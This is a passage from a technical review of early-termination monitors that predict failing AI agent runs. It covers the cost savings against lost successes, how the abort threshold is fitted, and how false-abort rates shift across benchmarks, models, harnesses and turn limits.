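*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tradeoff on 361 desktop tasks. Ending runs at the monitor's alarm saved 28.3% of output tokens but reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. By the break-even formula, each success took about 20% fewer output tokens, but the agent solved 29 fewer tasks. The alarm can instead trigger a stronger model to correct the agent. Kumar and colleagues used this kind of help to rerun 46 successful tasks that a more sensitive alarm had wrongly flagged, and 38 succeeded again.

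### Refitting the threshold

Every predictor here needs a threshold score at which it ends the run. Liang and colleagues set theirs using 90 successful runs from a separate set of coding tasks. Crossing the threshold once ends a run, so they took the highest failure score in each run and chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of these runs. The actual false-abort rate was 1.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although the agent was the same and the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both benchmarks.

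Liang and colleagues suggest that false alarms were more common on Pro partly because its runs were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise one. The median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which adds only one check, so run length probably explains little of the difference. Successful runs on Pro must also have been harder for the monitor to distinguish from failures.

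Changing the model can have the same effect. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model but kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. Changing the harness matters too. On Terminal-Bench, EarlyEval cut 25.4% of steps when its training data excluded the tested agent's model, but only 17.7%, even with a lower confidence threshold, when the data excluded the agent's harness.

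A larger budget adds checks, so false alarms can accumulate. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives the example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones.

The turn limit also changes which runs are worth stopping, because a run that can't finish in ten more turns may finish in fifty. A predictor trained under a short limit learns to treat some slow runs as failures only because the limit ended them. Under a longer limit, it would stop runs that now have time to succeed. If the limit is lowered instead, the predictor won't stop some runs that no longer have time to finish.

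Refitting requires a fair number of successful runs from the new set-up. With 90 such runs and a 5% target, only four determine the threshold, and the true false-abort rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. *Doomed from the Start* accounts for this uncertainty by requiring a statistical lower bound on the share of successful runs kept, rather than the observed share, to meet the target. This makes the threshold more cautious when there are few runs, so it saves less compute.
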